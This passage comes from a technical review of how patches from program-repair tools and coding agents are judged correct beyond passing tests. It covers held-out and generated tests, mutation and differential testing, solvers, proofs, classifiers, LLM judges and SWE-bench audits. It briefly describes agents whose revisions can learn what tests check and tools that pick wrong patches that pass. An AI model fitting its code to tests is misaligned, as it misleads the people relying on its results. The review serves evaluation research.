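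The exact numbers depend on the model. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The general pattern also appears in mathematical reasoning. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), people and language models re-marked solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the accepted solution was wrong.

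The resampling argument still applies to better models, because it assumes only that some wrong programs pass a fixed set of tests and that attempts are independent. Today's coding agents often break the second condition by reading the error message from a failed test and revising their code. This can make the next attempt more likely to be correct, but it can also show the agent what the tests check, which makes a wrong program more likely to pass. The formula can't be used to predict which effect will be larger.

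### Comparing two systems when some patches have no verdict

Researchers often want to know which of two repair systems is better, and they may not need a verdict on every patch to find out. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) shows when the missing verdicts could change the answer.

The method compares two systems that each choose one patch per bug from the same set of candidates. Some patches are known to be correct, because they match the developer's fix or because a reviewer approved them. Others are known to be wrong, usually because they failed a test. The rest passed every test but nobody reviewed them. Nafis calculates the difference between the two systems' success rates for every combination of verdicts on these unreviewed patches. The range from the lowest difference to the highest is the *decision interval*. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the comparison is *decided*,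 since the same system wins whatever the missing verdicts are. If it includes zero, the comparison is *open*.

Nafis gives an example with four bugs. Call the two unknown patches x and y.

| Bug | System A's patch | System B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct: matches the developer's fix | wrong: failed a test |
| 2 | same patch as B | same patch as A |
| 3 | x: passed, not reviewed | wrong: failed a test |
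| 4 | wrong: failed a test | y: passed, not reviewed |

Let x and y each equal 1 if the corresponding patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Bug 2 adds the same amount to both scores, so A's lead over B is (1 + x − y)/4. The lead is smallest when x = 0 and y = 1, which gives 0, and largest when x = 1 and y = 0, which gives 2/4. A could therefore be tied with B or ahead by as much as 50 percentage points. Researchers commonly count every unreviewed patch as wrong, which here would give A a 25-point win.

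One more test could establish that A is ahead, but only if it shows that y is wrong. A's lead would then be (1 + x)/4, which is at least 25 points whatever the value of x. If the test instead shows that x is wrong, the lead becomes (1 − y)/4, which could still be zero.

Without bug 1, A's lead is (x − y)/3, and no amount of testing can decide the comparison. If every unknown patch is wrong, the two systems tie. A new test can show that an unknown patch is wrong but not that it is correct, so however many tests the researchers run, a tie remains possible and the interval still includes zero. The same reasoning works for any number of bugs. If the two systems tie when every unknown patch counts as wrong, tests alone can't separate them, and someone has to show that an unknown patch is correct.

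Nafis applied the method to an archive of 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, generated by 14 versions of several language models. Nafis compared a program that picks the most promising patch for each bug with 16 other ways of picking. Only 3.9% of the patches had no verdict, and the existing verdicts were enough to decide 12 of the 16 comparisons. The other four were with the methods that scored closest to the program. Counting patches without a verdict as wrong would have made the program appear to beat three of these methods by 1 to 3 points and tie the fourth.

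Tests could not settle the fourth comparison, even after Nafis ran three rounds that took 34.7 hours of computer time. Re-running some copies of the developers' fixes that the archive had wrongly recorded as failing took less than an hour and settled it by showing that certain patches were correct. With all the added evidence, the program won all 16 comparisons. At least 29 verdicts would have to be wrong to reopen any of the first 12 results, but two of the last four would reopen if just two verdicts were wrong.

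Before a further round of tests, Nafis published predictions for eight open comparisons, saying that one would be decided and seven would stay open. All eight predictions were right, which supports the method, though the seven were easier to get right. With other sets of patches, the interval was often too wide to decide a comparison. For example, all five comparisons stayed open when Nafis had another model write new patches for the same Defects4J bugs. The interval also does not account for chance in the selection of bugs, so a system that wins on these 488 bugs might lose on others.

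SWE-bench rankings have the same problem, as Nafis points out, because the benchmark counts every patch that passes as correct. Suppose one agent resolves 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and another resolves 340. If 20 of the first agent's accepted patches are wrong and only 5 of the second's are, the second agent has actually solved more tasks, 335 to 330. Stronger tests could uncover those errors. But by Nafis's standard, no number of tests could decide between the agents unless someone has confirmed that some of the patches are correct, because all the accepted patches might be wrong, which would leave the agents tied at zero. This standard is very strict, since it gives the possibility that all 690 accepted patches are wrong as much weight as any other, although that is extremely unlikely for agents this capable. Most people would accept a ranking on weaker evidence, but they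 would need an estimate of how many accepted patches are wrong, which a pass rate doesn't provide.

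## How do further tests separate right outputs from wrong ones?

The simplest way to find wrong programs among those that passed is to run more tests. These should be *held-out tests*, which were not used to produce or choose the program, like the second suites that Smith and colleagues used for grading.

Wu and colleagues count a test as held out only if its content and results both stay hidden until the repair tool has made its final choice. Hiding only the content isn't enough, because a tool that sees the results can choose a wrong patch that passes. Suppose a tool has 20 wrong patches for a bug, and a hidden suite accepts one wrong patch in ten. If the tool submits a patch at random, the suite will probably reject it. But if the tool first learns which patches pass, there is an 88% chance that it finds at least one wrong patch that the suite accepts.

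### Tests made from the developer's fix

Writing held-out tests by hand is slow, because someone has to think of the inputs and work out the right answers. When a developer's fix exists, a computer can do both jobs:

1. Generate inputs for the fixed program.
2. Run the fixed program on them and record what happens, including any error, as the expected result.
3. Run these tests on the fixed program a few more times and discard any that fail, since their results vary from run to run.
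4. Run the remaining tests on the candidate patch. One failure is enough to label it overfitting.

Ye and colleagues ran generated tests on 638 plausible patches that 14 repair tools had produced for Defects4J bugs. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of them overfitting and 257 correct. The tests caught 274 of the 381 overfitting patches, or 72%.

How the generator chose its tests mattered more than how many it produced. Randoop, which strings together random method calls, produced about 4.3 million tests that caught 118 of the overfitting patches. EvoSuite, which evolves its tests to reach as many branches of the code as possible, caught 248 with about 200,000 tests. Together they caught only 9 of the 37 overfitting patches for Closure, a JavaScript compiler that needs complicated inputs.

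Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 16 failed at least one test. All 16 were among the 97 that researchers had judged equivalent to the developer's fix by reading them. The other 160 were the same as the developer's fix apart from formatting and comments, and none of them failed. Ye and colleagues examined the 16 and concluded that ten had been wrongly labelled correct, and the people who had originally labelled them agreed in every case.

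Two of the ten were patches for the same bug. The developers had fixed it by inserting `next(pos)` inside an `if` block. A tool called CapGen inserted the same statement one or two lines earlier, outside the block, so it runs whether or not the condition holds. The patched program ran out of memory on ten of the generated tests, which a person reading the two versions would probably not foresee.

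The other six failures were false alarms:

- One test set a required accuracy to about −1,397, which makes no sense, but the generator had no way of knowing that the number should be positive.
- Two patches raised the right error from a different function.
- One patch returned a number that differed from the expected one in the fifteenth decimal place, because the developer's fix looked the value up in a table instead of calculating it.
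- Two alarms came from imperfections in the developers' own fixes. In one of these cases the patch was arguably better, since it raised an error for an invalid number that the developer's version silently accepted.

Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.3% (6 of 257 patches). But 160 of those patches were copies of the developers' fixes, which were very unlikely to raise a false alarm. Without them and the ten mislabelled patches, the rate is 6 of 87, or about 7%. This is a better estimate of the false alarm rate for correct patches that differ from the developer's.

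The method works only when someone has already written a fix, so it suits benchmarks better than new bugs. EvalPlus used it to expand HumanEval's tests, and PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS apply related checks to coding agents' patches.

### Reaching a line and checking its result

*Coverage* is the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. A test can't expose a fault in code it never runs. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the suites that caught overfitting patches averaged 84% coverage, while those that didn't averaged 51%.

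But a test can also run a faulty line without checking what the line does, as when most of libtiff's test scripts ignored the image that the program produced. *Mutation testing* measures whether a suite would notice mistakes. It starts from a working program and makes copies of it, called *mutants*, that each contain one small deliberate error. The suite's score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Take this function:

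```python
def f(x):
    if x < 999:
        x = x + 1
    return x
```

Mutant A leaves out the addition, mutant B changes `<` to `>`, and mutant C changes 999 to 1000. All three suites below run every line of the function.

| Test suite | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Run `f(33)` and `f(2000)`, and check that no error occurs | none |
| Check that `f(33)` is 34 and `f(2000)` is 2000 | A and B |
| Also check that `f(999)` is 999 | A, B and C |

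The first suite has full coverage but would accept almost anything. The second checks the results but has no input near the boundary, where mutant C gives wrong results.

The share of mutants that a suite accepts estimates *a*, the chance that a wrong program passes, but only for programs with the kind of mistake the mutants contain. Since *a* was higher for strong models than for weak ones in Iyengar's measurements, a suite that catches nearly every swapped comparison could still miss many of a strong model's errors. Some mutants are also correct. For whole numbers, changing `x < 999` to `x <= 998` makes no difference, so no test should catch that mutant, and somebody may have to work out why it survived.

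### Searching for a difference

A generator that picks whole numbers at random is unlikely to try 999. *Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results, and it works best when the search is steered towards inputs on which they might differ. Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, introduced DiffTGen, a tool that does this for a buggy program and its patched version.

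Suppose a patch changes `x < 999` to `x < 1000`. DiffTGen adds a dummy statement to the patched program that runs only when one condition is true and the other false, which for whole numbers means when x is 999. It then uses EvoSuite to search for an input that reaches the dummy statement. If the two versions give different results on that input, an oracle is needed to determine which is right. The experiment used the developer's fix as the oracle.

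One of the bugs was in a Java function that turns text into true or false. It should return false for "tru", but it tried to read a fourth letter and crashed. The function handles three-letter words by checking for "yes", first with a lowercase y and then with a capital Y. Nopol, a tool that repairs `if` conditions, replaced the check for a capital Y with a condition that is always true at that point. The function now returns false for "tru", since the last two letters aren't "es", and the patch passes the original tests. DiffTGen took less than four minutes to find the input "@es", for which the patched function wrongly returns true.

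Of 89 patches from four tools, ten clearly matched the developers' fixes, and Xin and Reiss treated the other 79 as suspect. DiffTGen found tests that exposed 39 of the 79 as wrong. Nobody had established that all 79 were wrong, so this isn't a detection rate. Of the 39, 34 broke something that used to work and 18 replaced one wrong result with another, so some did both. Thirty one-minute searches exposed more patches than a single thirty-minute search (39 versus 27).

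DiffTGen can miss incomplete fixes. If a patch leaves the program's behaviour on a buggy input unchanged, the old and new results agree and DiffTGen reports no difference. Tests made from the developer's fix can catch such a patch because they compare its behaviour with the right behaviour. This may be one reason DiffTGen caught only 143 of Ye and colleagues' 381 overfitting patches, about half as many as their own method. Another is that it missed some patches that crashed, since a crash could leave it with no values to compare.

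### Checks that need no developer's fix

When a bug is new, there is no fix to supply the expected results, but almost any program is expected not to crash and not to read or write memory it isn't allowed to use. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, based a tool called Opad on these expectations. Opad creates inputs for C programs by *fuzzing*, which means randomly altering existing inputs and keeping the altered versions that reach new parts of the code.

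Opad rejects a patch if the patched program crashes on an input that didn't crash the buggy program, or if it makes more memory errors than the buggy program did. It compares the two programs instead of requiring an error-free run because large C programs have other bugs. For 53% of the bugs in the study, even the correctly patched program failed some test that the buggy program also failed.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, or 75%, but 248 of the rejected patches were for one bug in the libtiff image library. Opad rejected every patch for that bug, including the correct one, so it didn't separate right from wrong there. Without that bug, it rejected 73 of 179 overfitting patches, or 41%.

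Opad rejected the correct libtiff patch because of an out-of-date check elsewhere in the program. The buggy version stopped before reaching that check, while the repaired version reached it and crashed. Opad rejected correct patches for two other bugs for similar reasons and kept the correct patches for ten. In all three rejections, it had found a real fault that the patch exposed but did not cause.

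When Yang and colleagues combined Opad with the repair tool SPR, the number of bugs SPR fixed correctly rose only from 11 to 12. SPR stops at the first patch that passes, so Opad has to reject every wrong patch that comes before the correct one.

PATCH-SIM uses a different kind of evidence. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, reasoned that a correct patch should hardly change how the program runs on tests that already passed, and should clearly change how it runs on tests that failed. They record each run as a *trace*, the sequence of statements that the program executes, and measure the distance between two traces a and b as

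1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)

where LCS(a, b) is the longest sequence that can be made from both traces by deleting items, and the bars stand for length. If a program ran statements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the patch and 1, 2, 5 after it, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest distance on any passing test is 0.25 or more, or if it is at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests.

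Comparing a test's execution traces from before and after a patch can expose a wrong patch even when the tests check very little. In one Defects4J bug, a charting library raised an error when asked to draw a chart with no data. A Java version of Kali patched it by making the drawing method return immediately. The library no longer drew anything, but all the tests passed because they checked only for errors. The traces reveal the problem because a test that used to run the drawing code now skips it.

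PATCH-SIM also generates new inputs. It has no expected results for them, so it gives each one the pass or fail label of the existing test with the most similar trace on the buggy program. These labels are guesses, and the new inputs help only a little. PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches with them and 54 without them.

PATCH-SIM kept all 29 correct patches in the same collection. But when Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 fixes written by developers, it rejected 16 of them, or 8%. In ten of the 16, the program behaved almost exactly as before on the passing tests but ran different code, for instance by calling another method that does the same job. Keeping all 29 patches is weak evidence that PATCH-SIM rejects a smaller share of correct patches when tools write them. If it rejected 8% of all correct patches, it would have about a one in twelve chance of keeping all 29. Wu and colleagues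 cite a later study of other patches in which PATCH-SIM rejected 210 of 493 overfitting patches and 3 of 10 correct ones.

Opad's checks worked poorly when Xiong and colleagues adapted them to Java. Of the same 110 wrong patches, the checks caught none at first and three when given more tests. Java itself prevents most of the memory errors that Opad looks for in C.

### When the expected results come from the buggy program

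A generator can also take its expected results from the program that needs repair. Yu and colleagues, who devised the calculator example, tested this with UnsatGuided, a method that gives the generated tests to Nopol so it can look for a better patch.

Many of these tests are right, because a buggy program still handles most inputs correctly. But on the inputs the program gets wrong, the generator records the wrong answer as the expected one. UnsatGuided tries to remove these incorrect tests by adding tests one at a time. If Nopol can no longer find a patch that passes all the tests, UnsatGuided assumes the new test is wrong and drops it.

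The calculator shows what this can and can't achieve. Its `add` function wrongly subtracts when x is 10, and its two original tests cover `add(10, 8)` and `add(5, 5)`. Here are three tests that a generator could produce from it:

| Generated test | Expected result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `add(5, 6)` is 11 | right | UnsatGuided keeps it, and it rules out the patch that returns `2 * x` |
| `add(10, 8)` is 2 | wrong | It contradicts an original test, so UnsatGuided drops it |
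| `add(10, 3)` is 7 | wrong | It contradicts nothing, so UnsatGuided can keep it |

The first test prevents a regression. The third is harmful because a correct patch fails it, while the incomplete fix, which corrects only `add(10, 8)`, passes. Better filtering would remove the third test but wouldn't supply the right answer for `add(10, 3)`. Generated tests of this kind can protect behaviour that was already correct, but they don't contain the right outputs for inputs the program got wrong.

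The experiment confirmed this. Nopol alone found plausible patches for 42 of 224 Defects4J bugs, and only two were correct. To grade the patches, Yu and colleagues used the developers' fixes to correct the expected results of the generated tests. These tests exposed 26 of the 40 wrong patches, 13 as incomplete fixes and 19 as regressions, with six in both groups. The other 14 passed every generated test, and a person had to read them to find that they were wrong.

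With UnsatGuided, regressions became less severe in 16 of the 19 cases, and in six the tests no longer detected any. Incomplete fixes improved in two cases, got worse in two and stayed the same in nine. The grading tests weren't entirely held out, since they included those that UnsatGuided had just used. But Yu and colleagues usually ran the test generator 30 times for each bug and graded every patch on the tests from all the runs, so UnsatGuided hadn't used most of the grading tests to produce the patch being graded.

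Although there were fewer regressions, the number of correct patches rose only from two to three when Yu and colleagues checked one new patch per bug by hand. Wu and colleagues note from another study that adding tests during repair can reduce the number of correct patches, because the tool spends time running the tests instead of trying more patches.

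## Can correctness be judged without more tests?

A new test can show that a patch is wrong but can't show that it is right. Other checks examine the code instead of running it on more inputs. Some can prove that a patch is correct, while others only estimate how likely it is to be correct.

### Comparing the code with the developer's fix

The simplest check is whether a patch matches the developer's fix. An extra space or comment would make the raw text differ, so researchers often compare *syntax trees*, which record the code's structure without its layout. `x+1` and `x + 1` have the same tree, but `1 + x` has a different one, even though it gives the same result for numbers.

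If the trees match, the patch is as correct as the developer's fix, regardless of the test results. Nafis used this to find errors in archived test results. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly. When the whole fix lies inside the method that the model rewrote, the copy has to pass, so a recorded failure must be a fault in the test harness. In an archive of patches for Defects4J bugs, 10.7% of such copies were recorded as failing. On bugs that both GPT-4 and the repair model RepairLLaMA had fixed with an exact copy, the figures were 33.5% for GPT-4's copies and 2.5% for RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the two models by these records would therefore have unfairly penalized GPT-4.

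A mismatch with the developer's code is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developer's code. Some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. A rule that required a match would have rejected all 45.

Measuring how similar a patch's text is to the developers' fix doesn't help much. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) scored this similarity for 200 patches from one coding agent, half of which passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Even with the cut-off that worked best on those same 200 patches, similarity predicted the test result only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A difference of a few characters can matter a great deal, as with the five-character `str()` missing from the 25 Django patches.

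### Asking a solver for a difference

An equivalence checker tries to establish whether two programs behave the same on every input. It combines both programs into a logical formula that is true for any input x on which their results differ. It then passes the formula to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such an x, anyone can run both programs on it and see the difference. If it proves that there is none, the programs are equivalent on all the inputs that the formula covers.

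These two Python functions both halve a whole number:

```python
def f(x): return int(x / 2)
def g(x): return x // 2
```

If x can be anything from 0 to 1,000, the two programs give the same output for every input, so they are equivalent within that range. If x can also be negative, the solver may return −3 as an input on which they differ. Dividing −3 by 2 gives −1.5, and `int` drops the fraction to give −1, while `//` rounds down to −2.

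A much higher upper bound exposes another difference. The `/` operator produces a floating-point number, which has limited precision. The smallest positive input for which the functions differ is 9,007,199,254,740,995, where `f` returns a result that is one too high. Random tests on ordinary numbers would never reveal this, but a solver that models floating-point arithmetic exactly can find it.

No tool can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so practical checkers limit the size of the inputs or the number of times a loop can run. If two programs first differ on the eleventh pass through a loop and the limit is ten, the checker will miss the difference.

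Bounded checks work best on short pieces of code that handle data of a fixed size. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,400 pairs of programs, takes some of its pairs from a superoptimizer, a tool that searches for faster versions of short machine-code programs. The superoptimizer uses tests to discard most of the wrong candidates quickly, then formally verifies the candidates that remain. In one pair, both programs count the 1s in a 64-bit number, one with a loop and the other with a single processor instruction. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, but the superoptimizer proved the two programs equivalent. The machine-code programs in the benchmark are 8 to 29 lines long.

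Ugare and Chandra consider a fully formal check impractical for large software projects, because someone would first have to define the exact meaning of every language and framework involved. Database queries are more promising because they use a much smaller language. People also have to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues, for example, ignore rounding errors in programs that run on graphics processors, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

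### Specifications and proofs

The solver can't say whether `f` or `g` is right about −3, because that depends on which way the programmer wanted to round. A *formal specification* puts the intention into logic. If r is the result for x and the programmer wanted to round down, the specification is

2r ≤ x ≤ 2r + 1

For −3, `g` returns −2, which meets the specification because −4 ≤ −3 ≤ −3 is true. But `f` returns −1, which violates it because −2 ≤ −3 is false. If the programmer had wanted to round towards zero, the specification would be different and `g` would be the faulty function.

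A test generator can try any permitted input and check the result against a specification, so nobody has to supply a reference solution or work out each expected answer. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which a tool called Pex searched for violations this way. Such a search can miss violations, so some researchers instead use a verification tool, which tries to prove that the program meets its specification on every permitted input.

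Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021) did this for patches from seven repair tools. They started with Java programs that they had formally specified and verified, then made versions with exactly one bug each. About 59% of the patches were correct, compared with 16% of the 819 patches that Williams and colleagues collected from ten older tools. The programs had to be simple enough to specify and verify, which probably made them easier to repair, so 59% may be too high for ordinary software.

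A stricter method is to require a proof with each program and have a *proof checker* verify every step. A sound checker rejects any proof with a faulty step, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

Proof checking removes the limit on resampling. If "correct" means meeting the specification, every program that passes a proof checker is correct. A weak model may need a thousand attempts to produce a program that passes, but that program is as trustworthy as one from a strong model that passes on the first attempt.

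The remaining risk is that the specification doesn't match what people meant. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and this is easy to prove. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without that condition, drawing programs until one passes is as risky as it was with weak tests, because a useless program will always pass.

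Better theorem provers make proofs easier to produce, but someone still has to write the specification. For the Django task, that person would have had to specify whether a numeric password is a permitted input, which wasn't stated in the ticket.

### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

Most bugs come with neither a formal specification nor a finished fix, so researchers have trained *classifiers*, models that learn from patches labelled correct or overfitting and then predict the label of a new one. The learned classifiers that Williams and colleagues timed took less than ten seconds per patch.

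Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness*, trained more than 500 such models to find the best way to present code to them. They tried hand-chosen features, sequences of words and symbols, syntax trees, and graphs that also record how data moves through the program. Graphs worked best, but only slightly, as the top model of each kind was between 80% and 84% accurate.

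Renaming a variable can change these models' verdicts, a weakness that some of the same researchers tried to correct in *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026). They took 18 rules from SPAT, an earlier tool that rewrites code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Applying the rules to about 485,000 pieces of code produced 1.2 million variants. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model, to represent variants of the same code similarly and different code differently, before training it further on labelled patches. ComPass correctly judged about 88% of 2,274 Defects4J patches, six percentage points better than the best earlier method. It also outperformed the other methods on projects it hadn't seen in training.

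Williams and colleagues asked whether such tools save a developer any work. For each bug, they counted the patches a developer would read before reaching a correct one, assuming the developer reads only patches the tool accepts and gets to the correct one last. They compared this with the number of patches a developer would have to pick at random for a 95% chance of seeing a correct one. Across five tools, random picking did at least as well as the tool on 71% to 96% of 45 bugs, depending on the tool. For the only two learned classifiers among them, the figure was 76% for LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, and 84% for the one by Tian and colleagues.

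These percentages somewhat understate how well the tools did, because every patch was correct for 16 of the 45 bugs, and no tool could beat random picking on those. Among the other 29 bugs, random picking matched or beat LLM4PatchCorrect on 18 and Tian and colleagues' classifier on 22.

A more serious fault was that the classifiers often rejected every correct patch for a bug. LLM4PatchCorrect did this for 21 of the 45 bugs, and the other classifier did it for 29. A developer who trusted them would have concluded that the repair tools had not fixed those bugs. LLM4PatchCorrect judged 80% of all the patches correctly, but a program that rejected every patch would have scored 84%, because 84% of the patches were wrong. It caught 87% of the wrong patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones. On patches from RepairLLaMA, those figures fell to 77% and 37%.

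Williams and colleagues did not test ComPass, which may well be better. Its published scores imply that about half of the patches in its evaluation were correct, and that it misjudged roughly 12% of the correct patches and 12% of the wrong ones. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 patches of which only 160 were correct. It would accept about 141 of the correct patches and about 101 of the 840 wrong ones, so 58% of the patches it accepted would be correct. That would help a developer decide which patches to read first, but it would not be good enough for accepting patches automatically.

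The error rates may differ on other sets of patches. Wu and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which the learned classifiers did worse than before. It tested nine patch checkers on 1,988 patches from a single repair tool, only 83 of them correct. The ComPass patches came from more than 30 repair tools. Williams and colleagues object to such pooled collections because their mix of right and wrong patches can differ from what a developer would see.

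### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also judge a patch without special training. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave judges only an issue and a patch, and asked whether the patch resolved the issue. The patches came from 35 agents working on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges read the whole project and the test code, but not run anything. It used 128 patches, half of which had passed, from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues.

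| Judge | Could read | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | issue and patch | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | issue and patch | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | issue and patch | 40% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | project and tests | 55% | 6% |
| GLM-5 | project and tests | 84% | 6% |

The first three rows give Li's medians across the 35 agents. The last two are calculated from He and colleagues' published accuracy and F1 scores, which count a missing verdict as an error.

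All five judges were much more likely to accept a bad patch than to reject a good one, so their approval is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Approval multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by a factor equal to the share of good patches the judge accepts divided by the share of bad patches it accepts. This factor is between 1.1 and 1.9 for the five judges, compared with ten for a test suite that lets through one wrong program in ten.

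The medians don't show how much the results varied between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. Judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, just as Iyengar found that strong models' wrong programs are more likely to pass tests. A judge's errors are hard to correct for because their rate changes with the agent. When Li measured each judge's error rates on one version of an agent and used them to adjust the score of the next version, the average error in the estimated difference between the versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

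Both experiments counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the tests, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the tests. Li had another language model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of the patches, this time with access to the developer's fix and the tests. Of 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, it rated 41 correct. Of 175 that had passed the tests but that most of the judges had rejected, it rated 86 wrong. Of 70 that had passed the tests and that all the judges had accepted, it rejected only 2.

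A judge may therefore be more useful for flagging suspicious patches that pass the tests than for replacing the tests. But GPT-5.5 could miss the same errors as the judges, and no person had checked its verdicts.

### Making the judge show its work

Ugare and Chandra gave the judge an easier question: would two patches for the same issue get the same test results? These lines come from two patches to Django that print the last two digits of a year:

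```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

Claude Opus 4.5 first answered that both patches would print 76 for the year 476. Python's built-in `format` function would do that, but this Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so Patch 1 crashes.

The model found the mistake when it had to fill in a template with what each patch changes, which steps the program takes in each test, and whether the results differ. Ugare and Chandra tried this on 170 difficult pairs of patches, of which 100 had the same test results and 70 did not. Without the template, the model wrongly called 15 of the 70 equivalent and 22 of the 100 different. With it, the errors fell to 12 and 7, so most of the improvement came from wrongly calling fewer pairs different. The model also took nearly three times as many steps with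 the template.

When one of the two patches was the developer's fix and the judge could read the new tests, the judge was 93% accurate on the 200 patches, compared with 73% for text similarity. Predicting test results without running the tests could save a lot of computing when a company trains a model on many thousands of patches. But a judge that predicted every result correctly would still accept all 25 faulty Django patches, because those patches pass the tests.

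He and colleagues had ordinary software enforce the template. The model can't give a verdict until it has cited the relevant lines of code for each test it examined, and it must provide more evidence to accept a patch than to reject one. Under these rules, GLM-5 accepted about 56% of the failing patches instead of 84%, but it rejected about 18% of the passing ones instead of 6%. For Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, the overall improvement was too small for the researchers to claim an effect.

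It is harder to judge whether two programs are equivalent on all inputs than on a few tests. In early 2025, the best of 17 models on Li and colleagues' *EquiBench* was right 78% of the time. The models tended to call two equivalent programs different when one was a heavily restructured version of the other. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that even simple rewrites could make models get such judgments wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the scores are out of date.

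Some companies already use judges to filter patches. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes one that decides which of a repair agent's patches engineers will see. On a benchmark based on engineers' preferences, it rejected 83 patches, of which 11, or about one in eight, were fine. The developers accepted this error rate because poor patches waste reviewers' time and could make them lose trust in the tool.

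When a model says that code is faulty, the claim can often be checked by asking the model for an input that triggers the fault and running the program on it. In a test of this approach by He and colleagues, GLM-5 was given 142 small Java methods that could crash because of a missing value, along with a repaired version of each. The model crashed all 142 faulty methods. It also submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired ones, but none worked. The examples were artificial and covered only one kind of bug, but the same model had accepted 84% of failing patches when it could only read the code.

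## How often are language models' bug fixes wrong when they pass?

Most of GenProg's passing patches were wrong. Language models do better, but studies disagree on how much better, finding that between 1% and 34% of their passing patches were wrong. The differences come as much from how researchers looked for mistakes as from how many mistakes the models made.

Repair is easiest when the model is told which function is faulty. D4C, a 2024 repair system, uses a language model to fix bugs that lie within a single function. Its developers judged 30 (14%) of the 210 patches that passed the tests to be incorrect.

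In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Defects4J bugs. Two researchers read a sample of 812 repairs and found errors in 72.7% of them, or about 590. Of these faulty repairs, 16.38%, or about 97, were overfitting patches, meaning they passed the tests despite being wrong. The remaining 222 repairs had no errors, so they passed too. About 30% of the roughly 319 passing patches were therefore wrong.

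The 30% figure is rough, partly because the same patch could appear in the sample more than once. The researchers also judged passing patches by comparing them with the developer's fix, and people can disagree about those comparisons. In a charting library, copying an empty time series caused an error because the code asked for items 0 to −1. Claude's patch treated an empty series as a special case and kept the old copying method, while the developers replaced the method. The researchers classed Claude's patch as overfitting, but someone who cared only about the reported error might have accepted it.

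### Tests that SWE-bench doesn't run

In SWE-bench, an agent has to find the fault in a whole project. The grading tests are hidden, so the agent can't fit its patch to them as GenProg did, but it can still misunderstand the issue or break something else.

In an early audit, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan and colleagues (2024) read the passing patches from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, and attributed 31% of the passes to weak tests. Other patches passed because the material given to the agent already contained the solution. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, so weak tests explain only part of the drop.

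Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches from three agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's other test files, which SWE-bench leaves out, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developer's fix passed. In one Django task, an agent changed the encoding of session data, so the existing decoding function could no longer read it.

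These 68 errors are among the hardest to dispute in any of the audits, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the researchers left out tests of coding style and tests whose results varied from run to run.

### Searching for differences with PatchDiff

The researchers then built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool that compares an agent's patch with the developer's fix:

1. It skips any patch that matches the developer's fix apart from comments.
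2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that either contain changed code or lead to it.
3. For each function, it shows GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both patches and the relevant code. It asks for tests that pass on one version and fail on the other, and gives the model up to two rounds to correct faulty tests.
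4. It runs each remaining test 20 times on each version, and keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

One of the patches that PatchDiff exposed was for a task called sympy-22714. Sympy's `Point2D` creates a point from two coordinates and should reject imaginary ones. When users turned off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). In simplified form, the relevant lines are:

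```python
# original check
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError

# agent's patch: skip the check when evaluation is off
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError

# developer's fix: ask whether the imaginary part is non-zero
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError
```

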